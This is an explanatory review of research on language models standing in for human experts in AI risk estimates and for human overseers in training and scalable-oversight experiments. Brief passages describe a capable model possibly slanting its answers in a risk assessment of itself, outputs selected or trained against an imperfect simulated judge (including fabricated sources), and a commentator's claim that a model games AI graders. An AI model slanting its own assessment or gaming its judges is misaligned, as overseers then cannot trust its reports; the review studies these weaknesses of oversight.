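For example, if 10 criminal groups each made 200 attempts a year, and each attempt had a 1% chance of succeeding and causing $500,000 of damage, the expected harm would be $10 million a year. The analysts estimate each factor without AI, then again for AI systems of increasing ability.

Past incidents help analysts estimate the risk of attacks without AI, although attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks. These incidents provide little evidence about AI systems that don't exist yet. Developers have scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), but these scores don't measure the probability of harm. The analysts therefore ask experts how likely attackers would be to complete a given step of an attack if they used an AI system that could solve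 a given test task but nothing harder.

Estimates of biological risk also rely on expert judgment. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert estimated a 0.3% yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several hypothetical capabilities.

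A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, guessed that experts would do better if analysts described the AI system and asked for the yearly risk directly, instead of splitting the risk into so many parts. Krys, one of the researchers behind the cyberattack models, replied that in the team's experience narrower questions worked better. Narrower questions also create far more work, because every part needs its own estimate.

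### How a Delphi study runs

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. A facilitator sends every expert the same questions and briefing. Each expert answers alone and gives written reasons. The facilitator then circulates a summary of the estimates and the main arguments, including those for unusually high or low figures, without saying who made them. The experts revise their estimates, and the process repeats until the estimates stop changing much. The facilitator then combines the final estimates, for example by taking the mean or median.

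Answering alone keeps experts from anchoring on a colleague's number, and anonymity makes it easier to disagree with someone senior. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this approach to rate 24 AI risks, and the experts judged each more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) used a variant in which experts meet to discuss their first estimates and then revise them once. For each quantity, every expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those values. For example, an expert might give a best guess of 35% and be 80% confident that the truth lies between 20% and 50%. Experts choose their own confidence level because this is thought to make their ranges less overconfident.

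The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts worked on only one of the nine risk models the team had to fill in. That model had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had up to 50 sets of estimates to make in each of two rounds.

### The same steps with language models

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) gave every role in the study to a language model. Lorenz and Fritz wrote prompts for five expert personas, including a compliance officer and a security specialist with ten years' experience of detecting attacks. Each simulated expert received the briefing and produced an estimate, a plausible range and written reasons. Another copy of the model acted as mediator and summarised the spread of estimates and the arguments on each side, without names or a recommendation. The simulated experts read the summary and revised their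 estimates. The researchers then took the mean, or the median where a few very high estimates would have dominated.

Rerunning one human study with a simulated panel cost $1.69 and took five minutes. A three-round Delphi study with human experts typically takes three to four months, and some experts charge several hundred dollars an hour. An analyst can also rerun a simulated panel with new evidence or a clearer question, without the earlier answers affecting the new ones.

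Murray and colleagues used a shorter procedure. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer once as each of five cybersecurity experts and averaged the results. They left out feedback and revision because a second round had not noticeably improved the estimates in early trials, although it does in most human Delphi studies.

### Two panels, one ransomware model

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Murray and colleagues had their human and simulated panels estimate the same factors for ransomware attacks on small businesses.

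The simulated panel's probabilities differed from the human panel's by at most 6% on average, and never by more than 15%. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because both panels had seen the estimate without AI for each factor and a probability can't rise above 100%. A panel that raised every starting figure slightly might also have come fairly close.

The panels disagreed much more about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, and the simulated estimates of these were often lower, by up to 70%. Such errors compound when the risk model multiplies its factors. For example, if a simulation estimates the chance of success correctly but puts attackers, attempts and damage each 40% too low, its total is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, of the correct figure. In the actual comparison, the human panel's estimated increase in total risk was sometimes more than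 ten times the simulated panel's.

The simulated experts also differed less from one another. In estimating total risk, the human panel gave more weight to extreme outcomes as the AI systems became more capable, which makes sense for systems nobody has seen in use. The simulated estimates showed no such pattern.

Some of the simulated estimates were inconsistent. The prompt said that the AI system could solve the named task and every easier one, so a harder task should never have lowered the estimated risk, but sometimes it did. Murray and colleagues suggest that the simulated experts may have responded to how relevant each task looked, or that the tasks may have been ranked in the wrong order. Human experts also made mistakes. One gave identical estimates for every task on one factor, and another apparently ignored the starting value and gave a figure a third as large. But the humans saw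 all the tasks together, which makes it easier to be consistent, so a fairer test would show the simulated experts the whole list too.

Ranges that are too narrow can lower the estimated risk even when the best guess stays the same. For quantities such as damage, the team used a distribution with this mean:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

In two of the nine risk models, estimated risk fell when attackers gained access to the best AI of the time. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' narrow, symmetric ranges. Suppose that damage without AI is estimated at 10, with a range of 5 to 75 and a mean of 20. If a simulated expert keeps the estimate of 10 but gives a range of 8 to 12, the mean falls to 10, and the AI system appears to have halved the damage. The simulated experts had also argued that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers.

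Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine models. For the other eight, simulated experts made the estimates and one human reviewed them for implausible values. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

### Predicting scores that researchers can check

Agreement with experts can't show that a panel is right, so Lorenz and Fritz also tested their panels on questions with known answers. On three cybersecurity benchmarks, they hid one AI agent's success rate at a time. An agent here is a language model with tools for working on a computer. The panel estimated the hidden rate from the other agents' results and descriptions. For this test, they averaged five personas' estimates from a single round. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

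| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 panel | Claude Opus 4.1 panel | Average of the other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 5.7 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 4.5 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 5.6 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

The correlations between estimated and real success rates were between 0.91 and 0.98. Leakage of the scores into the training data explains little of this accuracy. When Lorenz and Fritz asked the models for the Cybench scores without supplying any other results, the errors rose to 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Claude Opus 4.1. With those results supplied, the errors for agents whose scores had appeared after each model's training data ended were 5.3 and 6.7 points, only slightly higher than for all agents.

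The panels' skill fell sharply when the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks. The correlation fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on Cybench and from 0.92 to −0.40 on CyberGym. On BountyBench, which has three types of task, the average correlation within each type fell from 0.71 to 0.30. The correlations can be negative because removing a high score lowers the average of the remaining scores, so a panel that guesses near that average will guess lower for the best agents than for the worst.

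Lorenz and Fritz reasonably take the collapse as evidence that the panels use relevant information. Most of that information came from the agents' names, and the description of the benchmark made little difference. In one example, a simulated expert put GPT-4o at about 30% because it was weaker than models that had scored 38% and 60% but stronger than one that had scored 22.5%. This reasoning is sensible, but it mostly requires general knowledge of which AI models are better. A tougher baseline than the plain average would rank the agents by general ability and place each one's score between those of its neighbours.

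The panelists' plausible ranges contained the true figure in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn readers not to treat these ranges as confidence intervals. But a risk model needs a measure of uncertainty for every factor, and an analyst who used these ranges would often understate the uncertainty.

### From test scores to real risks

Lorenz and Fritz treat accuracy on checkable questions, such as predicting benchmark scores, as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a panel's judgments about risks.

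How much we can learn from the Cybench test about estimating real risks depends on how similar the two exercises are. The panel had the scores of 19 other agents on the same 40 tasks. An analyst estimating how often criminals will succeed with a new AI system has no comparable data, such as the success rates of 19 groups of criminals using earlier systems. She must also infer the behaviour of attackers, victims and police from performance on a test, which the panel did not have to do.

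Most missing scores also fell within the range of scores the panel could see, whereas risk analysts often ask about systems more capable than any so far. The CyberGym test included one such case, an agent that outperformed all the others, and its deviation was the largest on that benchmark. Such cases soon become the relevant ones because capabilities rise quickly. According to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, the best Cybench scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025.

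### Comparisons with three human studies

Lorenz and Fritz also reran three human studies with simulated panels. In an earlier study by Murray's team, two human panels had estimated how likely attackers were to complete one step of an attack with help from AI systems at five levels of ability. The two panels' estimates differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates differed by an average of 5.0 points from those of the human panel that saw more risk, and so by at least 11.6 points from the other panel's. Claude Opus 4.1 generally estimated more risk than either human panel.

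Murray and colleagues, by contrast, report that their simulated experts resembled the more cautious human experts, who expected less help from AI. A simulated panel can therefore match one group of experts but not another, and which group it matches varies with the model.

The ransomware study shows this more clearly. Lorenz and Fritz's panels followed the human medians well on probabilities but not on counts. The table gives the final medians for the most capable AI system.

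| | Without AI | Human panel | GPT-5.1 panel | Claude Opus 4.1 panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attempts per year (the two multiplied) | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

Claude Opus 4.1's panel implied about 19 times as many attacks as GPT-5.1's and 13 times as many as the human panel. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the same developer, had instead underestimated quantities in Murray and colleagues' version. The written reasons don't explain the difference between GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, because both panels listed the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement, but attached very different numbers to them.

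The third study, published in 2019, asked specialists how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. Under strong warming, both simulated panels estimated about 65 mm by 2050, roughly half the human median of 120 mm. The original study could have been in the models' training data, but the mismatch suggests that they were not reproducing its results. For 2300, the two simulated medians differed by a factor of 2.6.

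Lorenz and Fritz then added measurements made after the study to the briefing, and GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%. They present this as a way to keep an old assessment up to date, but they don't claim that the size of the change is correct. The new measurements covered only a few years and departed from the earlier trend by 0.1 to 0.2 mm per ice sheet, less than their margins of error, yet the estimate for 2300 under strong warming dropped by 237 mm.

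### One ambiguous question

Both simulated panels gave surprisingly low figures for the average ransom in the ransomware study, below even the estimate without AI. The question asked for the average ransom across successful attacks. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that these victims pay $550,000 on average. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. The human experts started from $550,000, as the study's designers intended.

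The models' answers fit a defensible reading of the question. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded it to ask only about victims who pay, every simulated expert's estimate for the least capable AI system was within 6% of $550,000.

Written reasons are supposed to let a facilitator catch this kind of problem. Claude Opus 4.1's written reasons showed no sign of it, and Lorenz and Fritz found the multiplication only in the longer reasoning the model produced before answering. They also had a human panel's figures for comparison. In a study that used only simulated experts, ten answers in two clusters might have looked like ordinary disagreement.

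The feedback round then made the problem worse. One of Claude Opus 4.1's simulated experts had used the intended reading and estimated $575,000, but cut its estimate to $275,000 after the mediator's summary showed that it was an outlier. GPT-5.1's lone dissenter kept its figure and explained that the others seemed to be mixing the size of the ransom with the chance of payment.

### Are five personas five opinions?

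Averaging reduces only the errors that panelists don't share. Suppose that each of n estimates has an error variance of σ² and that the errors of any two panelists have a correlation of ρ. Then:

variance of the average's error = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

Extra panelists shrink only the part that is divided by n. However many there are, the variance never falls below ρσ². Dividing σ² by the variance of the average gives the number of independent estimates that the panel is worth:

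| Correlation between errors | 5 panelists | 50 panelists | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 50 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) measured this correlation on rough numerical estimates with known answers, using 2.5 million answers from 15 openly available models. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model typically had a correlation of 0.91, so 30 answers were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. Three rounds of debate between copies of a model removed 93% of their disagreement but did not change the error they shared.

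Those copies all had the same prompt, whereas personas are meant to make panelists differ. In Lorenz and Fritz's version of the ransomware study, personas made only a small difference. In the first round, two personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 points, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8. After feedback, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points. The gap between models was still 4.4, as expected, because each panel used one model and was not shown the other's estimates. In the study with two human panels, replacing the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters" (people with outstanding forecasting records) changed the panel's average by 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.1.

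Five personas may give similar estimates because they are all accurate or because they share the same errors. An analyst can't tell which when the risk is unobservable, because only the disagreement between personas is visible. Suppose that each panelist is typically off by 10 points and the errors have a correlation of 0.9. The five estimates will have a standard deviation of only about 3 points, and the usual formula for independent estimates will give their average a standard error of 1.4 points, even though the average will typically be off by about 9.6.

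**Using several models** helps somewhat. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, errors from different models had a correlation of 0.59, which would make 30 answers equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. Mixing five models of similar accuracy cut the error by 6.6% compared with teams built from one of them, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. All of their models were fairly small, but larger ones may not be more independent, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer. Correlated errors also reduce the number of independent votes when models judge other models' answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges count as about 2.2 independent votes, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten count as about 3.5.

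*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. The 0.77 is partly a result of how Spiro measured error, which was the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0). Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors because they faced the same events. The comparison with people would be more convincing if the human figure came from the same questions.

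Human experts share errors too, since they read the same reports and hear one another's arguments, but they seem to keep more of their disagreement. In the ransomware study, one measure of spread fell between rounds from 0.73 to 0.55 for the human panel and from 0.49 to 0.19 for Claude Opus 4.1's panel. GPT-5.1's panel had little disagreement to begin with, at 0.10. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and by the gap between different models.

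### What would count as validation?

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed these methods. Some participants worried that simulated experts were too new and too little tested. There was also strong interest in whether they could work, because human experts are scarce and expensive. Several of the paper's authors had helped to build Murray and colleagues' simulated panels.

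Jackson and colleagues raise the concern that the method is circular, because the risk estimates come from the same kind of system being assessed. A more capable model might recognise that it was taking part in a risk assessment and slant its answers. Policymakers, who are used to relying on human experts, might give little weight even to accurate estimates.

They also describe a dilemma: nobody can show that a model of catastrophic risk is accurate without comparing it with real outcomes, which the model is meant to prevent. AI risk analysts have no record of past outcomes to check a model against, as insurers do for floods.

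Parts of a risk model can still be tested. Some developers already run trials that measure how much better novices perform a task with an AI system than without one. A simulated panel could estimate the result before the trial ends, which would test the panel on something much closer to a real risk than a benchmark score. Researchers can also plant errors. Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a human reviewer, and he objected to all three. Researchers could give the same altered figures to a simulated reviewer.

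Consistency checks are easier to run but show less. When Murray and colleagues based the same estimates on two different benchmarks, the simulated results agreed to within 3.6 points, but a panel with a stable bias would also pass that test.

The accuracy required of the estimates depends on their use. Jackson and colleagues note that a safety limit may call for cautious, high estimates of risk, while rough estimates may be enough to decide which protective measures to fund first. If a simulated panel underestimated every risk by half, the ranking of those measures would not change. But Murray and colleagues' simulated panel matched the human panel on the chance of success and gave much lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers. An agency that relied on such estimates could spend too much on blocking individual attacks and too little on deterring people from launching them.

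## Simulating the people who oversee AI systems

An overseer's judgment changes what an AI system does, while an expert panel only gives advice. Developers train the system to earn the overseer's approval or require that approval before the system acts. People can't judge everything that AI systems now produce, so language models increasingly do the judging for them.

### Raters in training, judges in experiments

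Developers have long trained AI assistants on human ratings. Raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer trains another model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score highly. AlpacaFarm, a 2023 research project, replaced the human raters with language models so that researchers could try out training methods cheaply. It added random errors to the simulated choices because human raters are inconsistent. Developers now routinely use ratings by models in training, often without trying to imitate any particular person.

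Simulated raters can lead researchers to different conclusions than human raters would. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) compared two ways for a system to learn a user's style from her edits to its summaries. One method showed the system her latest edits as examples, and the other kept a running list of her preferences. When GPT-4o played the users, both methods beat a system that learned nothing, but only the first round of edits helped. When 30 people did the editing, only the running list led to a clear improvement between the first summary and the last.

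GPT-4o also edited differently from people. Its revised summaries for children averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for people's. The human result is uncertain because the groups had only 8 to 13 members, and those using the running list seem to have mostly deleted sentences. But people do sometimes edit lazily or when tired, and the simulation did not reproduce this.

Models also stand in for people in research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully check. Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers* gives the example of models that write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to follow. In a typical experiment, a judge who knows less than the AI system decides whether its answer is right, and researchers compare ways of helping the judge. In many of these experiments, the judge is a language model.

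### Three meanings of an overseer's preference

Suppose an AI agent wants to delete some old files from a payment system, and an engineer has two minutes to decide whether to let it. She approves because the agent's summary looks tidy. If she had an afternoon and a colleague to consult, she would refuse, because auditors sometimes ask for such files. But a new privacy law that neither of them knows about requires the company to delete the files, so approval is the correct decision.

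If an engineer would approve a request now but not after reflection, and approving it is correct, then a simulation of her that approves it matches both her current answer and the correct one. That single decision can't show which of the two the simulation tracks.

| What the simulation should match | Why someone might want this | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Her answer now | To predict how well an oversight procedure will work in practice | Ask her |
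| Her answer after reflection | To train a system on considered judgments instead of hasty ones | Give her time, evidence and discussion, then ask again |
| The correct answer | To catch the system's mistakes | Use questions with known answers |

On questions of taste or value, there may be no correct answer beyond what people would accept after reflection.

### Persona judges in a debate

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) compared people with simulations of the same people. They recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block airborne particles less well than surgical masks.

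Each participant gave a verdict before and after three rounds of argument. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, while in others a single copy argued for one side, which was correct about half the time. The debates raised people's accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single copy, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

Rahman and colleagues then had GPT-4o act as the judge. In the persona version, the prompt gave a participant's age, gender, education, type of neighbourhood, politics and beliefs about the virus, vaccines and masks.

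| Judge | Accuracy after debate | Agreement with the human judge |
|---|---|---|
| People | 70.1% | |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o with a persona | 78.5% | 66.1% |

The personas made GPT-4o more accurate but no more like the people it was imitating. Two judges who are usually right will often give the same answer anyway. If their errors were unrelated, a person who is right 70.1% of the time and a persona judge who is right 78.5% of the time would both be right on 55% of claims and both wrong on 6%, so they would agree on 61%. The same calculation gives 58% for the plain judge. Actual agreement was about 10 points higher than calculated for the plain judge, but only about 5 points higher for the persona judge. This comparison is rough, because Rahman and colleagues measured agreement on the debates that people had seen, while the 78.5% comes from debates in which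 the debaters knew the judge's persona. Accuracy was 77.3% when the debaters did not know the persona.

The persona seems to have made the match worse for sceptics. Judges playing sceptics agreed with them 64.8% of the time, compared with 70.4% for the plain judge. But in the sessions with a single adviser, personas raised overall agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%. These figures are hard to assess without knowing how often two similar people agree with each other.

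It is unclear why personas raised accuracy, especially since half of them were given sceptical beliefs. GPT-4o may have been trained on the claims and their fact-checks, but that would also be true of the judge without a persona, which did no better than people.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that persona judges could help supervise advanced AI. The results support this if the goal is to get the correct answer. But using the persona judges to estimate how well debate works for real people would have overstated people's final accuracy by about 8 points.

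### Thirty-one federal judges and a sympathetic defendant

Professional judges can also fall short of the standard they are supposed to apply. In an experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, 31 American federal judges decided an appeal against a conviction for aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. In some versions of the case, the defendant regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation. In others, he showed no remorse and mocked the court. The versions also differed in whether an earlier decision by the same court supported the conviction or weighed against it. Judges are supposed to take such precedent into account and ignore how likeable the defendant is.

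In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the case to GPT-4o, which decided each of the four versions 25 times. The model followed the precedent more often than not, and the defendant's character did not affect its decisions. The human judges were harder on the unsympathetic defendant, and the precedent had no clear effect on them. The model and the judges differed most when the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent supported his conviction. GPT-4o upheld that conviction every time, while the judges upheld it 40% of the time. In the other three versions, the two differed by between 3 and 16 percentage points.

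The 40% is imprecise because each version had only about eight judges. Three of the 31 judges reversed the conviction after writing reasons that suggested they meant to uphold it. If those were slips made under the one-hour time limit, the judges' answers after reflection would have been closer to GPT-4o's.

Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model decide more like the judges:

| Prompt | Result |
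|---|---|
| Predict how 25 federal judges would vote | 17 or 18 votes to uphold in every version |
| Take sympathy into account, as real judges do | Still no effect of sympathy, and the effect of precedent disappeared |
| Decide as a legal realist, who looks beyond the formal rules | Upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction every time, now with arguments from policy |
| Assess the lower court's decision as a legal scholar | An effect of sympathy appeared |

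As Posner and Saran describe the last result, the model agreed more often with convicting the *sympathetic* defendant. This is the opposite of what the judges did, so the result is less encouraging than it sounds, although Posner and Saran count it as a step toward the judges.

Newer models did not solve the problem. Across the four versions, GPT-4o's rate of upholding the conviction differed from the judges' by 21 points on average, and Gemini 3 Pro's by about 60. GPT-4.1 came within 7 points at one temperature setting but was 25 points off at another, where it tended to rule against the precedent. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the cues about the defendant's character because it received only summaries of the longest documents. But those cues were in the statement of facts and the lawyers' briefs, which it received in full.

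Their other explanation is more convincing. None of the human judges mentioned sympathy when explaining their decisions. A model that learns about judging from published opinions learns the reasons judges give, which leave out some of what influences them. The same could happen when a model simulates people who oversee AI systems. Their rating guidelines and written comments describe how they are supposed to judge, but contain little about boredom, haste or a tendency to favor confident prose.

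Posner and Saran do not think GPT-4o was the better judge, because law students in a similar experiment, like GPT-4o, followed precedent and ignored sympathy, and few people would prefer students to experienced judges. This argument is weaker than they suggest, since experience could make judges better at most of the job but worse at ignoring a likeable defendant. Still, people who think judges should sometimes bend the rules to avoid a bad outcome will consider the judges' behaviour wise, and more data about the model cannot settle whether they are right.

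### Simulating a change of mind

To predict what an overseer would say after reflection, a simulation has to predict both her initial view and how arguments would change it. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested both in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in the UK about a universal basic income, weight-loss drugs and penalty shootouts in football. Each person rated their agreement with a statement on a five-point scale, read three Reddit comments, and rated their agreement again. Six models then simulated each person from a persona that included demographics, personality traits and familiarity with the topic.

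When the persona also included the person's real starting view, five of the six models showed no significant lean in either direction. The models' average error for an individual still ranged from 0.64 to 0.90 points. It isn't clear that this is impressive, because people often didn't change their minds, so repeating the starting view would also have been right much of the time.

When the models had to guess the starting views as well as the final ones, all six got both significantly wrong. They gave too many neutral answers, a bias toward the middle that also appears in ratings. Removing the demographics and personality traits from the persona made no consistent difference in the three models tested, as long as the persona kept the real starting view.

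Even with the right starting point, the models shifted their positions more often than people did, but usually by a smaller amount. Their rankings of which comments people would find convincing were no better than random, with correlations to people's rankings between −0.04 and 0.02.

The wording of the statement affected some models more than it affected people. Gemini 3 Flash's simulated people lowered their support for a basic income by 0.54 points if the statement they rated was in favour of it, and by 0.05 points if it was against. Real people lowered theirs by 0.43 and 0.36 points respectively.

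Reading three comments involves very little reflection, and none of the topics concerned AI. But a company that wants to simulate how its safety reviewers would respond to new arguments should at least ask for their current views first, since it can't infer them from age and job title. Adding more rounds of simulated discussion could make the simulation less accurate. Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift", in which the errors from one round become the starting views for the next.

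### Choosing between safety proposals

Research is some of the hardest work to oversee because nobody knows in advance which projects will succeed. If AI systems take over more safety research, a person or an AI system will have to decide which of their ideas to pursue. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict the choices of experienced AI safety researchers.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, each responding to a question about AI safety. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each one. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. The model being tested has to predict which proposal that researcher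 preferred.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, got 60% right. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would get 77%. Most other models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Progress on other tasks therefore does not seem to have carried over to this one.

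The human estimate comes from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the researcher whose choice counted as correct. For each pair of proposals, Baig and colleagues drew one of these researchers' scores for each proposal and checked which was higher. The two scores often came from different people, and some people score more strictly than others, so this method may understate human agreement. Agreement was 83% where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, but there were only 50 such pairs.

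These percentages apply only to pairs that a confident researcher considered clear-cut. Across all confidence levels, the researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time before the discussion and 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% when only judgments with strong confidence after the discussion were counted, and it was higher still when a large difference in scores was also required. So for most pairs, the experts had no shared opinion for a model to predict.

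Fable 5 did much worse when both proposals responded to the same question. It got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals responded to different questions, and its overall score of 60% implies that it got only about a quarter right on the other 18, which is well below chance. Baig and colleagues found that models put too much weight on how directly a proposal answered the question, even though the instructions told them not to. Removing the question from the prompt improved the models' accuracy on same-question pairs by 17 points. Swapping the order of the proposals also changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

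TASTE measures agreement with researchers' considered judgments, so a model could disagree with them and still be right about which project would turn out better. Testing this would require carrying out both projects in a large number of pairs.

A model can also seem to agree with experts simply because it approves of nearly everything. *SoundnessBench* (2026), which also tests models on research proposals, reports that Llama 3.3 70B accepted every proposal that experts considered sound but recognised only 5.4% of the unsound ones. A more aggressive prompt raised recognition of unsound proposals to 55.6%, but the model then rejected about a quarter of the sound ones.

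### Picking the best of sixteen

A moderately accurate simulation may be good enough to estimate an average. It is riskier when a developer uses it to select outputs, because selection favours the outputs that the simulation overrates.

Suppose an AI system writes 16 answers to a request, and a simulated overseer picks the one it approves of most. Measure approval in standard deviations from the average answer, and suppose that it follows a normal distribution. The highest of 16 random draws from such a distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If simulated and real approval have a correlation of r, then:

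expected real approval of the winner = r × simulated approval of the winner

When simulated and real approval have a correlation of 0.5, the winner scores 1.77 on simulated approval but only about 0.88 on real approval. The other half of its apparent advantage comes from traits that raise simulated approval but don't affect real approval.

| Number of answers | Winner's simulated approval | Winner's real approval | Overstatement |
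|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 1.62 |

In this example, selection still helps, because the real overseer likes the winner better than an average answer, and choosing from more answers improves the winner further. But the developer would be wrong to believe the simulated score.

The result changes if the correlation does not hold for unusual answers. Suppose one answer in a hundred contains a fabricated source that makes it look authoritative. The simulated overseer scores such answers 5 standard deviations above the average, while the real overseer, who checks sources, scores them 2 below. A small test of the simulation would include few of these answers, if any. Among 16 answers, there is a 15% chance that at least one has a fabricated source, and such an answer will almost always get the highest simulated score. Among 1,000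 answers, several will almost certainly have one, so the developer will nearly always select an answer that the real overseer would reject.

Training has a similar effect to choosing from a very large number of answers, because it repeatedly adjusts the system toward whatever scores well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. That is one commentator's impression, but we would expect this kind of behaviour from selection by an imperfect judge.

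Developers can use some human ratings to correct the simulated average statistically, but this correction is little help in judging the winning answer, which is chosen because it scored above average. They would also need people to rate the answers that scored highest in the simulation.

### Human overseers are biased too

The discussion so far treats the real overseer's approval as the goal, but her approval is an imperfect guide to quality. A judge with fewer biases might be preferable even if it often disagreed with her.

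There is good evidence that people make poor overseers in some settings. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people's tendency to favour information that supports what they already believe, in this case that an AI system is probably right. They asked 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants could consult a model that they knew was usually but not always right. They answered 55% of the questions correctly on their own and 71% after talking to the model. They would have got 75% by accepting the model's original answers.

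A second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each checked GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Their final answers were 73% to 74% correct, while GPT-4's own were again 75% correct. The research made participants more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Giving participants a list of questions to investigate, written by GPT-4, did not improve their accuracy.

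In the first study, showing participants the model's arguments for both possible answers made them move less toward the answer the model favoured. It also made them more accurate when the model was wrong, which is when accuracy matters most for oversight. It did not significantly improve their overall accuracy.

Models have biases of their own when they check work. People often trust a recommendation more when it comes with a detailed explanation, but some models become more likely to reject a good one. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models review an AI assistant's restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements. They varied how thoroughly the assistant claimed to have checked its work, while the customer reviews that revealed the problem were always visible. The models caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations however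 detailed the assistant's account was, but some rejected more of the good ones as the account grew longer. In the worst case, wrongful rejections rose from 58% to 96%.

The longer accounts had little effect on the two Claude models in that study. For the other models, labelling each customer review with the restaurant's name reduced the problem considerably. But a company using one of the models that gave more suspicious responses to predict how its human reviewers would respond to detailed explanations could have got the direction of their response wrong.

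The selection example can show when a less biased judge is worth having. Suppose the aim is quality rather than approval, and a human overseer's approval correlates with quality at 0.4 while a model's correlates at 0.6. If the human picks the best of 16 answers, the chosen answer's expected quality is 0.4 × 1.77, or about 0.71 standard deviations above average. If the model picks, it is about 1.06. The model is the better choice here, however poorly it predicts the human's approval.

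This resolves the worry when there is a correct answer and researchers have compared both judges against it, as with the COVID-19 claims and programs with deliberately planted bugs. The test cases should also include answers that the system produced to score well with the model judge, because the judge's scores are most likely to stop correlating with quality there.

The argument is much weaker when nobody can check the answers. No one knows whether Fable 5 or the safety researchers are better at picking good projects, so calling the model less biased would be a guess. The argument fails altogether when the overseer's preference is the standard, as when a user wants summaries in her style.

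A simulated judge that never defers to AI systems can't show whether a procedure would stop people from deferring, so it doesn't help researchers who want to know how people will perform.

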